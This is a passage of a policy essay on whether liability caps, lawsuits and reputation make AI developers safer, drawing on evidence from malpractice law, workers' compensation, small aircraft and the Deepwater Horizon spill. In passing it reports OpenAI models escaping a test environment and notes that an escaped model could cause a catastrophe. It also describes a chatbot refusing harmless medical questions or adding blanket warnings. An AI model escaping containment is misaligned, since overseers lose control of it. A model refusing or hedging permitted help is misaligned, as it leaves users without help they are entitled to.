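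Losing government contracts could also hurt a developer, but in the clearest example so far, the government punished a developer for restricting how its technology could be used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, however the courts rule, and of customers who may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A developer that fears losing the government's business may therefore loosen its safeguards.

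Pressure from staff can also work for or against safety. Some researchers choose an employer for its safety practices, but the threat of mass resignations led OpenAI's board to take Altman back in 2023.

### How lawsuits feed reputation

Some economists treat reputation as a substitute for liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because they want to keep their customers and regulators watch them. In their view, the extra deterrence from lawsuits may not be worth the expense.

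The law professor Roy Shapira, who co-wrote the DuPont study, objects that reputation depends partly on lawsuits. People can punish a company only for what they know about it. In *Law and Reputation*, he argues that litigation reveals new facts, such as those in internal documents, and makes existing accusations more prominent and credible. Customers and investors can then use this information to decide whether to keep dealing with the company. Scaling back lawsuits could therefore weaken the reputational penalty too.

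DuPont's history fits this argument, since lawsuits produced both the candid emails and the health study. But *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law*, an earlier article by Shapira, analyzed media coverage of famous corporate cases and found that harsh criticism from a judge doesn't necessarily hurt a company's reputation. Companies can also limit the harm by settling before the most damaging documents become public, or by writing fewer of them.

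If the argument is right, the table understates the effect of a cap. Suppose that fewer lawsuits bring out less of the truth, so the reputational penalty falls from $15 billion to $10 billion. The precaution would then be worth $65 million a year under the cap instead of $90 million.

How much a liability limit discourages lawsuits depends on how it works. Plaintiffs' lawyers often take about a third of what they win, so even with a $10 billion cap on the total, they could earn more than $3 billion from one disaster and would still have a strong reason to look for evidence. A low limit on what each victim can recover would discourage them much more, and so would a liability shield that let a judge dismiss the case before the company had to hand over documents. A government backstop should discourage them least, because victims could still collect in full. Shapira's argument is therefore a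 stronger objection to shields and low caps than to a high cap or a backstop.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 a single resignation alarmed the public about AI without any court involvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He argued that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

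Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people dismissed his reply as marketing for Anthropic shortly before its share sale. It was harder to accuse Coxon of that, because he had resigned two months before his shares in the company would have vested (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

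Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A similar message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million, and one from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centers during 2026, and by September a poll found that 64 percent of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. If so, a developer can't easily predict which warning or accident will ruin its reputation, and the size of the reaction is weak evidence of how careless the company was.

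Within about 48 hours of the post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post led three senators with very different views on AI to support the same legislation. But the Senate's talks on a duty of care stalled before the end of the month.

AI companies also changed their public statements, and perhaps some of their practices. Within days, the leaders of the largest developers endorsed a slowdown. The White House accord, which followed later that month, also called for a board committee at each company to review the audits. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. They also report that, the day before,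 OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that in November Amodei compared Anthropic's approach to driving at 90 miles per hour when it could go 200. The comparison doesn't show how much the company has slowed down.

It's hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. In July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had already asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind. Coxon's warning also applied to the whole industry, so it gave each developer little reason to be more careful than its rivals. By contrast, a lawsuit can expose one company's decision to skip a particular test.

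An event study can't measure what the resignation cost Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither company's shares traded publicly in September. Anthropic's share sale two months later is a rough substitute. The Associated Press's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range, and by the end of the first day of trading the company was worth $1.75 trillion, less than the $2 trillion some had expected before the sale. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to other possible reasons for investors' caution, including a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and the election of lawmakers who opposed data centers, so the shortfall doesn't measure the reputational penalty. Investors still valued Anthropic at far more than the $965 billion of its last private funding round, even though the company warned them in its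 prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

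## What liability changed in medicine, products and workplaces

Economists have studied whether the threat of damages improves safety in hospitals, factories, cars and small aircraft. A fall in a company's share price shows what investors expect an accident to cost, but not whether liability made the company safer. The studies therefore rely mostly on natural experiments, in which a legislature or court changes who can sue, or for how much, in some places but not others. If injuries rise by 10 percent in states that cap damages and by 4 percent elsewhere, researchers attribute the extra 6 percentage points to the cap.

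Liability's effects differ by field, and four conditions seem to explain much of the difference. Liability works best when whoever could have prevented the harm pays for it, when insurance premiums depend on the payer's own record, and when courts reliably identify injuries caused by carelessness. The fourth condition is whether potential victims can protect themselves, since people who can't sue may take more care.

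### Damage caps and injuries in hospitals

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that patients could win in malpractice cases for noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared preventable harm in those states' hospitals with harm in 26 states that adopted no caps in those years. It combined 22 measures of harm, such as accidental cuts during surgery, using hospital records from 1999 to 2010. Preventable harm rose by 16 percent after the caps, and malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 percent, according to the account of the study in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022).

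If payouts fell by 31 percent while injuries rose by 16 percent, the average payout per injury fell by about 40 percent. The precaution formula predicts that a company expecting to pay 40 percent less per accident will accept about two-thirds more accidents, if each additional fixed sum spent on safety halves the remaining risk. The rise in hospital injuries was about a quarter as large. Doctors who want to protect their patients still have that reason to be careful under a cap, much like the leaders who would spend their company's money to spare strangers. The comparison is rough, because payouts cover many injuries outside the 22 measures and often come years after the injury.

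The study's main weakness is that only five states changed their laws. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an early version for Jotwell, quotes Zabinski and Black's concession that some other change in health care or regulation might explain the decline in safety. The extra harm also appeared gradually and did not include a noticeable rise in deaths.

Most research has found weaker effects or none. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 American studies completed since 1990. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no evidence that a greater threat of lawsuits saved lives, and five found limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an effect. Of the 16 studies of childbirth, nine found no effect and seven found limited evidence of one. Mello and colleagues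 call Zabinski and Black's result an outlier, though they found no obvious flaw in it beyond its narrow focus on one kind of cap.

They also describe how such studies could find deterrence where none exists. Doctors who fear lawsuits may admit patients who don't clearly need a hospital. If a cap on damages ends this habit, the patients still admitted are sicker on average and suffer more complications, even if doctors are as careful as before.

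Other problems could hide a real effect. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published alongside the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured the threat of lawsuits at least partly by claims or insurance costs. Careless doctors attract more claims, so a county with many lawsuits may have had worse care to begin with. Even if the lawsuits make its doctors more careful, that worse starting point can offset the improvement in the data. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know their own state's law, and they can't respond to a change they haven't noticed.

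Needleman fairly objects that many of the studies were too small to detect changes in rare events, so their failure to find a statistically significant effect is weak evidence that there was none. Needleman also writes that the estimates in all but one of the tort reform studies were consistent with weaker liability leading to worse care. That claim is hard to reconcile with the review, which lists several significant results in the opposite direction.

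The newest survey of this research, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally don't lead to worse outcomes for patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the work. The survey also includes a study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps, so Zabinski and Black's finding of harm is less isolated than the 2020 review implies. On balance, malpractice caps probably make hospitals slightly less safe, with the harm showing up more in injuries than in deaths, but a reasonable reader could still conclude that they have no effect on safety.

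### Who pays, and how insurers set premiums

A cap on malpractice damages mostly saves money for insurers. Doctors rarely pay a judgment themselves because awards seldom exceed their coverage. Insurers set premiums by specialty and region, so if a $500,000 claim raises premiums equally for 1,000 obstetricians, the one whose carelessness led to the claim pays $500, the same as each of the others.

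Under experience-rated insurance, the premium depends on the policyholder's own past claims, as it does for most drivers. Insurers can't easily do this for a single doctor, who has too few claims to distinguish carelessness from bad luck. Hospitals have more claims, so they often have experience-rated premiums or pay claims out of their own funds. This may be why Zabinski and Black, who measured harm in hospitals, found an effect that Engstrom thought surprising for doctors.

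Doctors still fear lawsuits, which take time and damage their reputations. Any malpractice payment on a doctor's behalf goes into a national database that hospitals can search. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) therefore expected doctors to respond more to the chance of a lawsuit than to the size of their insurance premiums. They examined American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when 25 states changed their liability rules.

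Some of those states limited joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect all of the damages from any defendant who shares the blame. A hospital that was 10 percent at fault, for example, might have to pay the share of a doctor who was 90 percent at fault. After the reforms, a plaintiff could demand the full amount only from a defendant who bore at least half of the blame, so doctors could rely less on a wealthier defendant to pay for their mistakes.

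Preventable complications of childbirth fell by 13 percent after joint liability reforms and rose by 6 percent after caps on noneconomic damages. Caesarean sections fell by about 7 percent after the joint liability reforms and rose by about 5 percent after the caps. Neither reform affected complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a breech birth, which makes it less likely that some other change in those states explains the results. But newborns' health scores did not change, and the finding about caps became less certain when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. The finding about joint liability held up better. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which obstetric care improved after such reforms, three with no effect and none in which it got worse.

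A similar problem arises when a start-up adapts a frontier developer's model and the product hurts someone. If the developer has to pay for the start-up's mistakes, the start-up has less reason to avoid them. If each company pays only its own share of the damages, the developer has less reason to check which companies it supplies, and the victim may collect little from the start-up. Hospitals and doctors can usually pay through their insurers, so the evidence from childbirth doesn't settle which rule would be safer for AI.

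Under workers' compensation, American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault, and insurers base large employers' premiums on their own injury records, a practice called experience rating. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared benefits with death rates and concluded that substantially more workers would die on the job without the program. Deaths are a better test than minor injuries because higher benefits encourage workers to report minor injuries. The study's main weakness is that states with generous benefits may have safer workplaces for other reasons, such as stronger unions.

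Employers seem to have responded to workers' compensation even though it pays little compared with a lawsuit. It doesn't cover pain and suffering, and workers usually can't sue their employer, but in exchange they are nearly certain to be paid. An employer with a 90 percent chance of paying $200,000 expects to lose $180,000, while one with a 5 percent chance of paying $2 million expects to lose only $100,000. A liability cap would therefore do less damage to AI developers' incentives, and might even improve them, if the same law made claims much easier to prove.

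Mello and colleagues favor making the hospital, instead of the individual doctor, primarily liable for medical mistakes on its premises, because hospitals are better placed to fix the procedures that lead to them. Sage and Underhill agree, because decades of research have traced most medical errors to how organizations work.

### Defensive medicine and clear duties

Liability can also lead people to take precautions that protect only themselves. Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide mainly to avoid lawsuits, such as a scan that is unlikely to help the patient. Spending on it raises x in the precaution formula without lowering p(x), the chance of an accident.

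*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measured how liability affects care using a rule in American military law. Active-duty service members can't sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their families can, and everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian one. The study compared the care that service members received at the two kinds of hospital, and used their families' care to adjust for other differences between the hospitals. It also tracked service members' care when military hospitals closed and they had to go to civilian ones.

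Service members who couldn't sue their military doctors received about 5 percent less inpatient care, measured by cost, and 22 percent less diagnostic testing than patients who could sue. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Frakes and Gruber, reports these results. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients' health. The findings may not apply to civilian care, because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary and service members are healthier than most patients.

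The bar on service members suing military hospitals is the nearest thing in medicine to a full liability shield, but it covered only some of the patients. The hospitals also treated families who could sue, so they still had a reason to train their staff and maintain safe equipment, which benefited service members too. A hospital that nobody could sue might behave differently. Courtemanche and Garuccio found mixed evidence on whether ordinary tort reforms reduce testing. In one study, spending on scans for Medicare patients rose after damage caps.

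The standard of care the law sets for doctors may matter more than the damages they could owe. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that changed the standard courts applied to doctors. Treatment seemed to improve when the law held doctors to higher clinical standards, and Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. But Frakes and Jena found no decline in treatment when states relaxed the standard or capped damages. One possible explanation is that doctors who had learned better methods had no reason to abandon them.

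Malpractice law gives doctors an unclear signal about what to do. The Harvard researchers found a low rate of claims in New York, and Engstrom reports that about one in six patients with a valid claim receives nothing. Mello and colleagues add that doctors complain they don't know what legally counts as negligence in a particular situation. A doctor who expects lawsuits to be almost random has more reason to order an extra scan for the record than to change how a ward works.

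AI developers could react similarly. A chatbot that refuses harmless medical questions, or attaches a warning to every answer, gives its developer evidence of caution to show a jury but may leave users no safer. The risk is greatest while courts haven't decided what reasonable care requires. A definite duty, such as testing a model for dangerous behavior in long conversations, would give developers a clearer target, but it would help only if the required test reduces harm.

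### When victims can protect themselves

Small aircraft are the best-known case in which less liability did not bring more accidents. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. The bar applied immediately to about 65 percent of the fleet. Manufacturers couldn't redesign planes they had sold decades earlier, so only owners and pilots could have caused any immediate change in these planes' accident rate.

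Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to separate the law's effect from that of a plane's age and design. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the cost. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the end of the manufacturer's liability reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 13.6 percent. Owners flew the exempt planes less, and less often at night. Helland and Tabarrok also found that pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Much of the improvement came from owners flying less and changing how they flew, so the risk per hour of flight fell by less than 13.6 percent.

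The study is carefully designed, but it tests how pilots and owners respond, not how manufacturers do. It can't show whether a company designs a new plane less carefully when it knows its liability will end after 18 years. In most industries, a cut in liability would lead manufacturers to take less care and customers to take more, so accidents could rise or fall.

Victims can also respond to liability rules for car accidents, which complicates the research. Under no-fault insurance, injured drivers collect from their own insurer and have a limited right to sue whoever hit them. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that traffic deaths increased in American states that adopted such laws. They found a similar effect when more drivers had insurance, which fits the idea that people drive less carefully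 when someone else will pay. The laws' effect is hard to isolate, though, because states chose when to change them and traffic deaths depend on much else, including roads and policing.

Engstrom reviews nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect of no-fault laws and calls the evidence mixed. Some researchers found a marked rise in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which went furthest in abolishing lawsuits, while others found no effect in American states. A weak effect would not be surprising, since drivers already risk dying in the crashes they cause, and the threat of a lawsuit adds little to that deterrent. AI developers' staff, by contrast, rarely face physical danger from their own products except in a catastrophe.

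Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) studied how tort reforms in American states affected all accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that the reforms together led to 24,000 fewer deaths, although deaths rose where states let courts deduct a victim's other insurance payments from the award. They argued that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper, and that people who expect less compensation take more care.

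This estimate deserves less weight than the aircraft study, because the researchers could observe none of the steps between a change in the law and a death. Accidental deaths have hundreds of causes, and states that passed reforms may have been growing safer anyway. Shepherd's own follow-up in 2008 found that some reforms were associated with fewer deaths, some with more, and others with no clear change. Mello and colleagues list that follow-up among the few studies in their review whose methods they doubted.

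### Liability and new products

Small-aircraft manufacturers' response to liability may have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and estimate that this reduced sales of new planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old planes instead. According to Nelson and Drews, the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to build their own planes, which crash more often. A recession and high fuel prices hurt sales in the same period, so these figures may overstate liability's effect.

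If a developer's newest model is also its safest, a lawsuit that delays its release can leave people using an older, more dangerous one. This is a reason for courts to compare a new model with whatever people would otherwise use. It is a weak argument for protecting a release that adds dangerous abilities, because keeping the old model would then be safer.

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that manufacturers with higher liability costs did more research, which they could use to make products safer, as long as those costs were low or moderate. At very high costs, they did less. Industries that invent more may also face more lawsuits because their products are new, so it is hard to tell whether liability caused the differences in research.

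In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after their states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Doctors who worry about lawsuits want equipment that prevents mistakes, so weaker liability reduces the demand for it. The finding supports Weil's argument that liability encourages companies to look for new precautions, although a patent doesn't prove that a device made anyone safer.

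Their later work, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), describes the opposite effect. When a jaw implant failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, its manufacturer went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied some of the material. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants because they earned too little from the business to justify the risk of lawsuits. Patents for such implants fell sharply. Congress later passed a law to protect the suppliers.

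A general-purpose AI developer might similarly withdraw from a use that earns little and attracts many lawsuits, such as emotional support or medical advice. The effect on safety would depend on where users went instead. They might turn to a doctor or a friend, or to a start-up with $1 million and an open-weight model. The developer is much less likely to give up coding agents, which are central to its business, even if they lead to many lawsuits.

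### Punitive damages and personal decisions

The evidence on punitive damages gives little support to Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses. Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety Torts* (1998) compared the few states that don't allow punitive damages with the rest. Companies in states without punitive damages did not have noticeably more toxic accidents or do worse on other measures of safety, so Viscusi concluded that punitive damages don't deter.

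Critics replied that a company based in a state without punitive damages can still face them elsewhere. With so few states on one side of the comparison, a real effect would also be hard to detect. Traditional punitive damages are rare and unpredictable, whereas Weil wants courts to calculate them from the size of the risk. Viscusi's result is a reason to doubt that traditional punitive damages would change much, but nobody has tested the kind Weil proposes.

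In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Jonathan Cardi, Randall Penfield and Albert Yoon describe an experiment in which they asked law students how likely they would be to take various risks. Different groups were told of different legal consequences. The threat of criminal punishment made students less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had little effect.

The experiment is more informative about individual employees than about companies, because the students were imagining a situation in which they had nothing at stake, while a company has lawyers whose job is to think about lawsuits before it acts. An engineer who skips a test won't personally pay the damages and may never think about them. Liability affects what that engineer does only if the company turns it into rules, deadlines and bonuses, as a hospital does when it responds to liability by changing how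 a ward works.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of harm from AI.

| Condition | A chatbot harms its user | An agent hacks a stranger | A catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for the harm it could have prevented | Yes, if the victim wins | Yes, if the victim wins | Only up to its assets |
| The cost follows the developer's own record | Yes, because it has little insurance | Yes, because it has little insurance | There is no record to follow |
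| Courts can connect carelessness with the injury | Sometimes | Often, if someone notices the attack | Easier for an escaped model than for misuse |
| Victims can protect themselves | Partly, but children and people in crisis much less | Only through ordinary computer security | Hardly at all |

Frontier developers pay for liability more as hospitals do than as doctors do. They have bought so little insurance that they bear most claims themselves, which ties their costs to their own conduct even more closely than experience rating would. That would change if they bought a lot of insurance, because insurers have few past claims from which to estimate a developer's risk, and those claims become less useful as new models come out every few months. If insurers charged every developer about the same, premiums would do as little to improve safety as they do in obstetrics.

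AI developers' liability meets the condition of proof least well, as the four earlier cases illustrated. In this respect, a developer is more like a doctor, whose patients seldom sue, than like an employer under workers' compensation.

Self-protection matters most for business customers. A bank can limit what an agent may do with its accounts, and it would probably set tighter limits if it couldn't sue the developer, much as owners of old planes flew less at night. Someone whose hospital shuts down because of an AI-written worm can't take a similar precaution. The aircraft study therefore gives no reason to expect strangers would be safe if developers were less liable to them.

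Most of these studies also concern accidents that happen every year, while the most disputed AI proposals would limit payment for disasters that have never happened. The malpractice caps in four of Zabinski and Black's five states were between $250,000 and $500,000 and applied to ordinary lawsuits. Few patients could have hoped to win more than $1.6 million for pain and suffering, and Currie and MacLeod estimated, with much less certainty than in their main results, that a cap at or above that amount would have had almost no effect on caesarean sections.

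The medical evidence is therefore most useful for judging a low limit on what each chatbot user could recover. Such a limit might make products slightly less safe, and the effect would be hard to detect. Evidence from hospitals, factories and small planes is no guide to the effects of a $10 billion cap, which would apply to far larger losses.

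## Oil spill liability caps and offshore drilling safety

Offshore drilling resembles the dispute over AI more closely than medicine does, because a federal liability cap was in force when a single accident caused tens of billions of dollars of damage. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while finishing a well for BP. Federal law capped the damages BP owed at $75 million, but BP eventually paid about $65 billion.

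### The $75 million cap and its exceptions

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes the companies that hold the drilling rights to an offshore well strictly liable for oil spills from it. Under the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, they owe all cleanup costs plus up to $75 million for other losses, such as income lost by fishermen and hotels.

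The cap doesn't apply if gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, even if a contractor was responsible. A breach removes the cap only if it was a proximate cause of the spill, although *Deepwater Drilling* (Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2011) suggests that any violation, however trivial, would do so. A company also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the cleanup.

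States can impose more liability than the Act does. In 2010 Texas and Florida had strict liability without a cap, while Alabama and Mississippi allowed uncapped negligence suits. Only Louisiana had copied the federal limit. The federal government could also seek penalties under the Clean Water Act. Cohen and colleagues estimate these at $5.5 billion to $21.5 billion for a spill of five million barrels, or 73 to 285 times the cap. They conclude that the cap was not generally binding, though it probably reduced expected damages somewhat by making some claims harder to bring.

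The Act combined a liability cap with a federal trust fund, which is financed by a tax on oil and covers cleanup costs and losses that the companies don't pay. In 2010 the fund could spend at most $1 billion on one spill. Operators also had to prove that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the worst spill they might cause. A company with ten platforms had to prove this only for the riskiest one. The highest requirement applied to any facility that could spill more than 105,000 barrels, about a fiftieth of what BP's well released.

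### How the Macondo well blew out

BP designed the Macondo well and directed the work. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Drillers hold back oil and gas with heavy drilling mud, then seal the bottom of the well with cement. If both barriers fail, the well can blow out. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reconstructs how this happened at Macondo.

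On April 9 the pressure of the mud cracked the rock at the bottom of the well. After that, BP's engineers worried most about cracking it again. They had the cement pumped slowly, used less of it than BP's guidelines called for, and chose a light mixture foamed with nitrogen. Three of Halliburton's laboratory tests had indicated that the foam was unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of those results in March, but nobody at BP seems to have examined it. Halliburton may have pumped the cement before finishing its last and most favorable test.

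Halliburton's software also predicted that the well needed more than the six centralizers BP had on hand. These devices hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so cement can surround it evenly. BP had 15 more flown to the rig but used only the original six after the team's leader objected that the new ones were the wrong type, might come loose and would take ten hours to install.

On April 20 BP sent home the technicians who were waiting to evaluate the cement, and relied instead on a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything flows in. The readings repeatedly indicated that oil and gas were entering, but the men on the rig persuaded themselves that the well was sealed. One of BP's supervisors later blamed a "bladder effect" for the readings, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report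 from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. The crew then replaced heavy mud with lighter seawater before installing a second barrier, and missed further warnings as the pressure rose. The explosion killed 11 workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days.

Neither government nor industry rules required a negative-pressure test or explained how to run one. Misreading the test was therefore not in itself a violation that would have lifted the liability cap. An AI law that lifted a cap for safety violations would have the same weakness, because developers have few detailed safety rules to break. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had 55 inspectors in the Gulf, enough to visit each production facility about once a year. The industry's trade association had spent years resisting the agency's attempts to require complete safety management systems.

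Delay was expensive because the rig cost about $500,000 a day to rent, according to a House committee letter quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*. The committee accused BP of repeatedly choosing risky procedures to save time and money. Fred Bartlit, the Commission's chief counsel, told reporters that the men on the rig had not knowingly risked an explosion to make money for BP (Claims Journal, 2010). These accounts are compatible. The Commission wrote that many of the risky decisions saved time and money, "whether purposeful or not" (quoted in Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around*, 2011).

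Some of those decisions also had a safety purpose. Less cement and slower pumping reduced the danger of cracking the rock. But the Commission found no good reason for removing so much mud before setting a second barrier. It traced most of the mistakes to poor management at all three companies. Transocean, for example, had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier but had not adequately passed on the lessons to the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

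### Who paid for the spill

BP waived the cap, and in June 2010 it agreed with the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims. The waiver probably cost BP little, because a federal judge ruled in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent, and gross negligence would have removed the cap anyway. BP estimated its costs at $40.9 billion by the end of 2010 and at about $65 billion, before tax relief, by 2018.

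Investors seem to have penalized BP more for these costs than for a loss of trust. Cohen and colleagues calculate that by June 1, 2010, BP had lost about $38 billion in market value beyond the general fall in share prices. That is close to BP's estimate of the spill's cost by the end of the year, $40.9 billion. This fits the earlier finding that polluters lose little from damage to their reputations, although BP's shares fell further later in June.

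BP's partners in the well paid much less than their shares of the bill. Neither waived the liability cap. Anadarko owned 25 percent of the well and settled with BP for $4 billion in 2011, when a quarter of BP's final cost would have been about $16 billion. MOEX, a Mitsui subsidiary, owned 10 percent and settled that year for about $1.1 billion.

In May 2010, Transocean asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 law. The law sometimes lets a shipowner pay no more than the ship and its earnings are worth after an accident, and Transocean's rig had little value left because it had sunk. The judge eventually refused, and assigned 30 percent of the fault to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. Transocean paid about $1.6 billion in penalties and settlements, whereas 30 percent of BP's cost would have been $19.5 billion.

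Contracts explain much of the difference. BP had promised to cover compensation claims against Transocean and Halliburton for oil that escaped from the well, and the judge enforced those promises. Transocean, whose crew had failed, and Halliburton, whose cement had failed, were therefore protected from most of the damages, regardless of the federal cap. BP had a strong reason to supervise them but did so badly. If a frontier developer promised to cover accident claims against its business customers, those customers would similarly have less reason to limit what an AI agent can do.

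### Whether the cap made BP careless

In *Liability and Financial Responsibility for Oil Spills Under the Oil Pollution Act*, the economist Greenstone (2010) told a House committee that the cap on oil spill liability subsidized drilling and poor safety, most of all where a spill would do the most damage. He acknowledged that nobody could know whether the Deepwater Horizon disaster would have happened without the cap.

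BP stood to lose billions of dollars even with the cap, since cleanup alone cost it about $14 billion. We can compare the cap's effect on BP's incentives with the effect of misjudging the size of a spill. Cohen and colleagues report that, before the disaster, the risk model used by the industry and the government put the most likely size of a large spill at Macondo at 4,600 barrels. At the roughly $13,000 a barrel that BP eventually paid, such a spill would have cost about $60 million.

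The table shows how much an extra safety test would have to reduce the chance of a spill to be worth its cost to BP, assuming the test takes half a day and costs $250,000 in rig rent.

| What BP expects a spill to cost it | Cost to BP | Reduction in risk that justifies the test |
|---|---|---|
| The spill in the risk model | $60 million | 1 in 240 |
| The actual spill, with damages capped and no fines | $14 billion | 1 in 56,000 |
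| The actual spill, as BP paid for it | $65 billion | 1 in 260,000 |

The cap reduces the value of the test by a factor of about five, while relying on the risk model reduces it by a factor of about 1,000. A company that trusted the model had little reason to think about the cap, because the spill it predicted would have cost less than the $75 million limit. These figures are rough, since the cost per barrel varies widely between spills, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

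Greenstone's side can fairly reply that a company with more to lose has more reason to check its risk model. The cap may also have discouraged the industry from investing in equipment to contain a deepwater blowout, which BP had to improvise. But a company that expects to pay billions for cleanup already has a strong reason to work out how large a spill could be. On this evidence, learning how much damage an accident could do might affect an AI developer's precautions more than a moderate change in a liability cap would.

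BP had also recently paid for a disaster. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and the company set aside $1.6 billion for claims. Half of each employee's bonus there had depended on cutting costs and only a tenth on safety. BP measured safety by injuries to workers, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Cohen and colleagues report that the head of BP's refining business never saw the critical audits of the refinery. BP promised to change its safety culture after Texas City, yet communication failed again at Macondo.

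Exxon responded differently to its own disaster, the Exxon Valdez spill, and rebuilt its safety system. In 2006 it abandoned Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf, because it feared a blowout, even though it had already spent around $180 million on the well. Both companies had paid heavily for an accident, so they probably differed in how their managers turned that experience into rules and bonuses. Two companies are too few to establish this, and Exxon may have been too cautious about Blackbeard.

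### Whether smaller operators took more risks

The cap and the threat of bankruptcy should matter more to companies smaller than BP. Of the 32 companies drilling in the Gulf's deep water in 2009, 16 had market values below $30 billion, according to Cohen and colleagues. A spill like BP's could have bankrupted any of those 16. Cohen and colleagues argue that raising the cap would do little to make such companies more careful unless the law also required them to prove they could pay.

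This argument is theoretical and includes no comparison of small and large operators' accident records. Such a comparison would be difficult because large companies drill many of the deepest wells, while smaller ones often buy aging platforms in shallow water. Boomhower's study of Texas is better evidence. It found that small producers became more careful once they had to post bonds, but it concerns wells on land.

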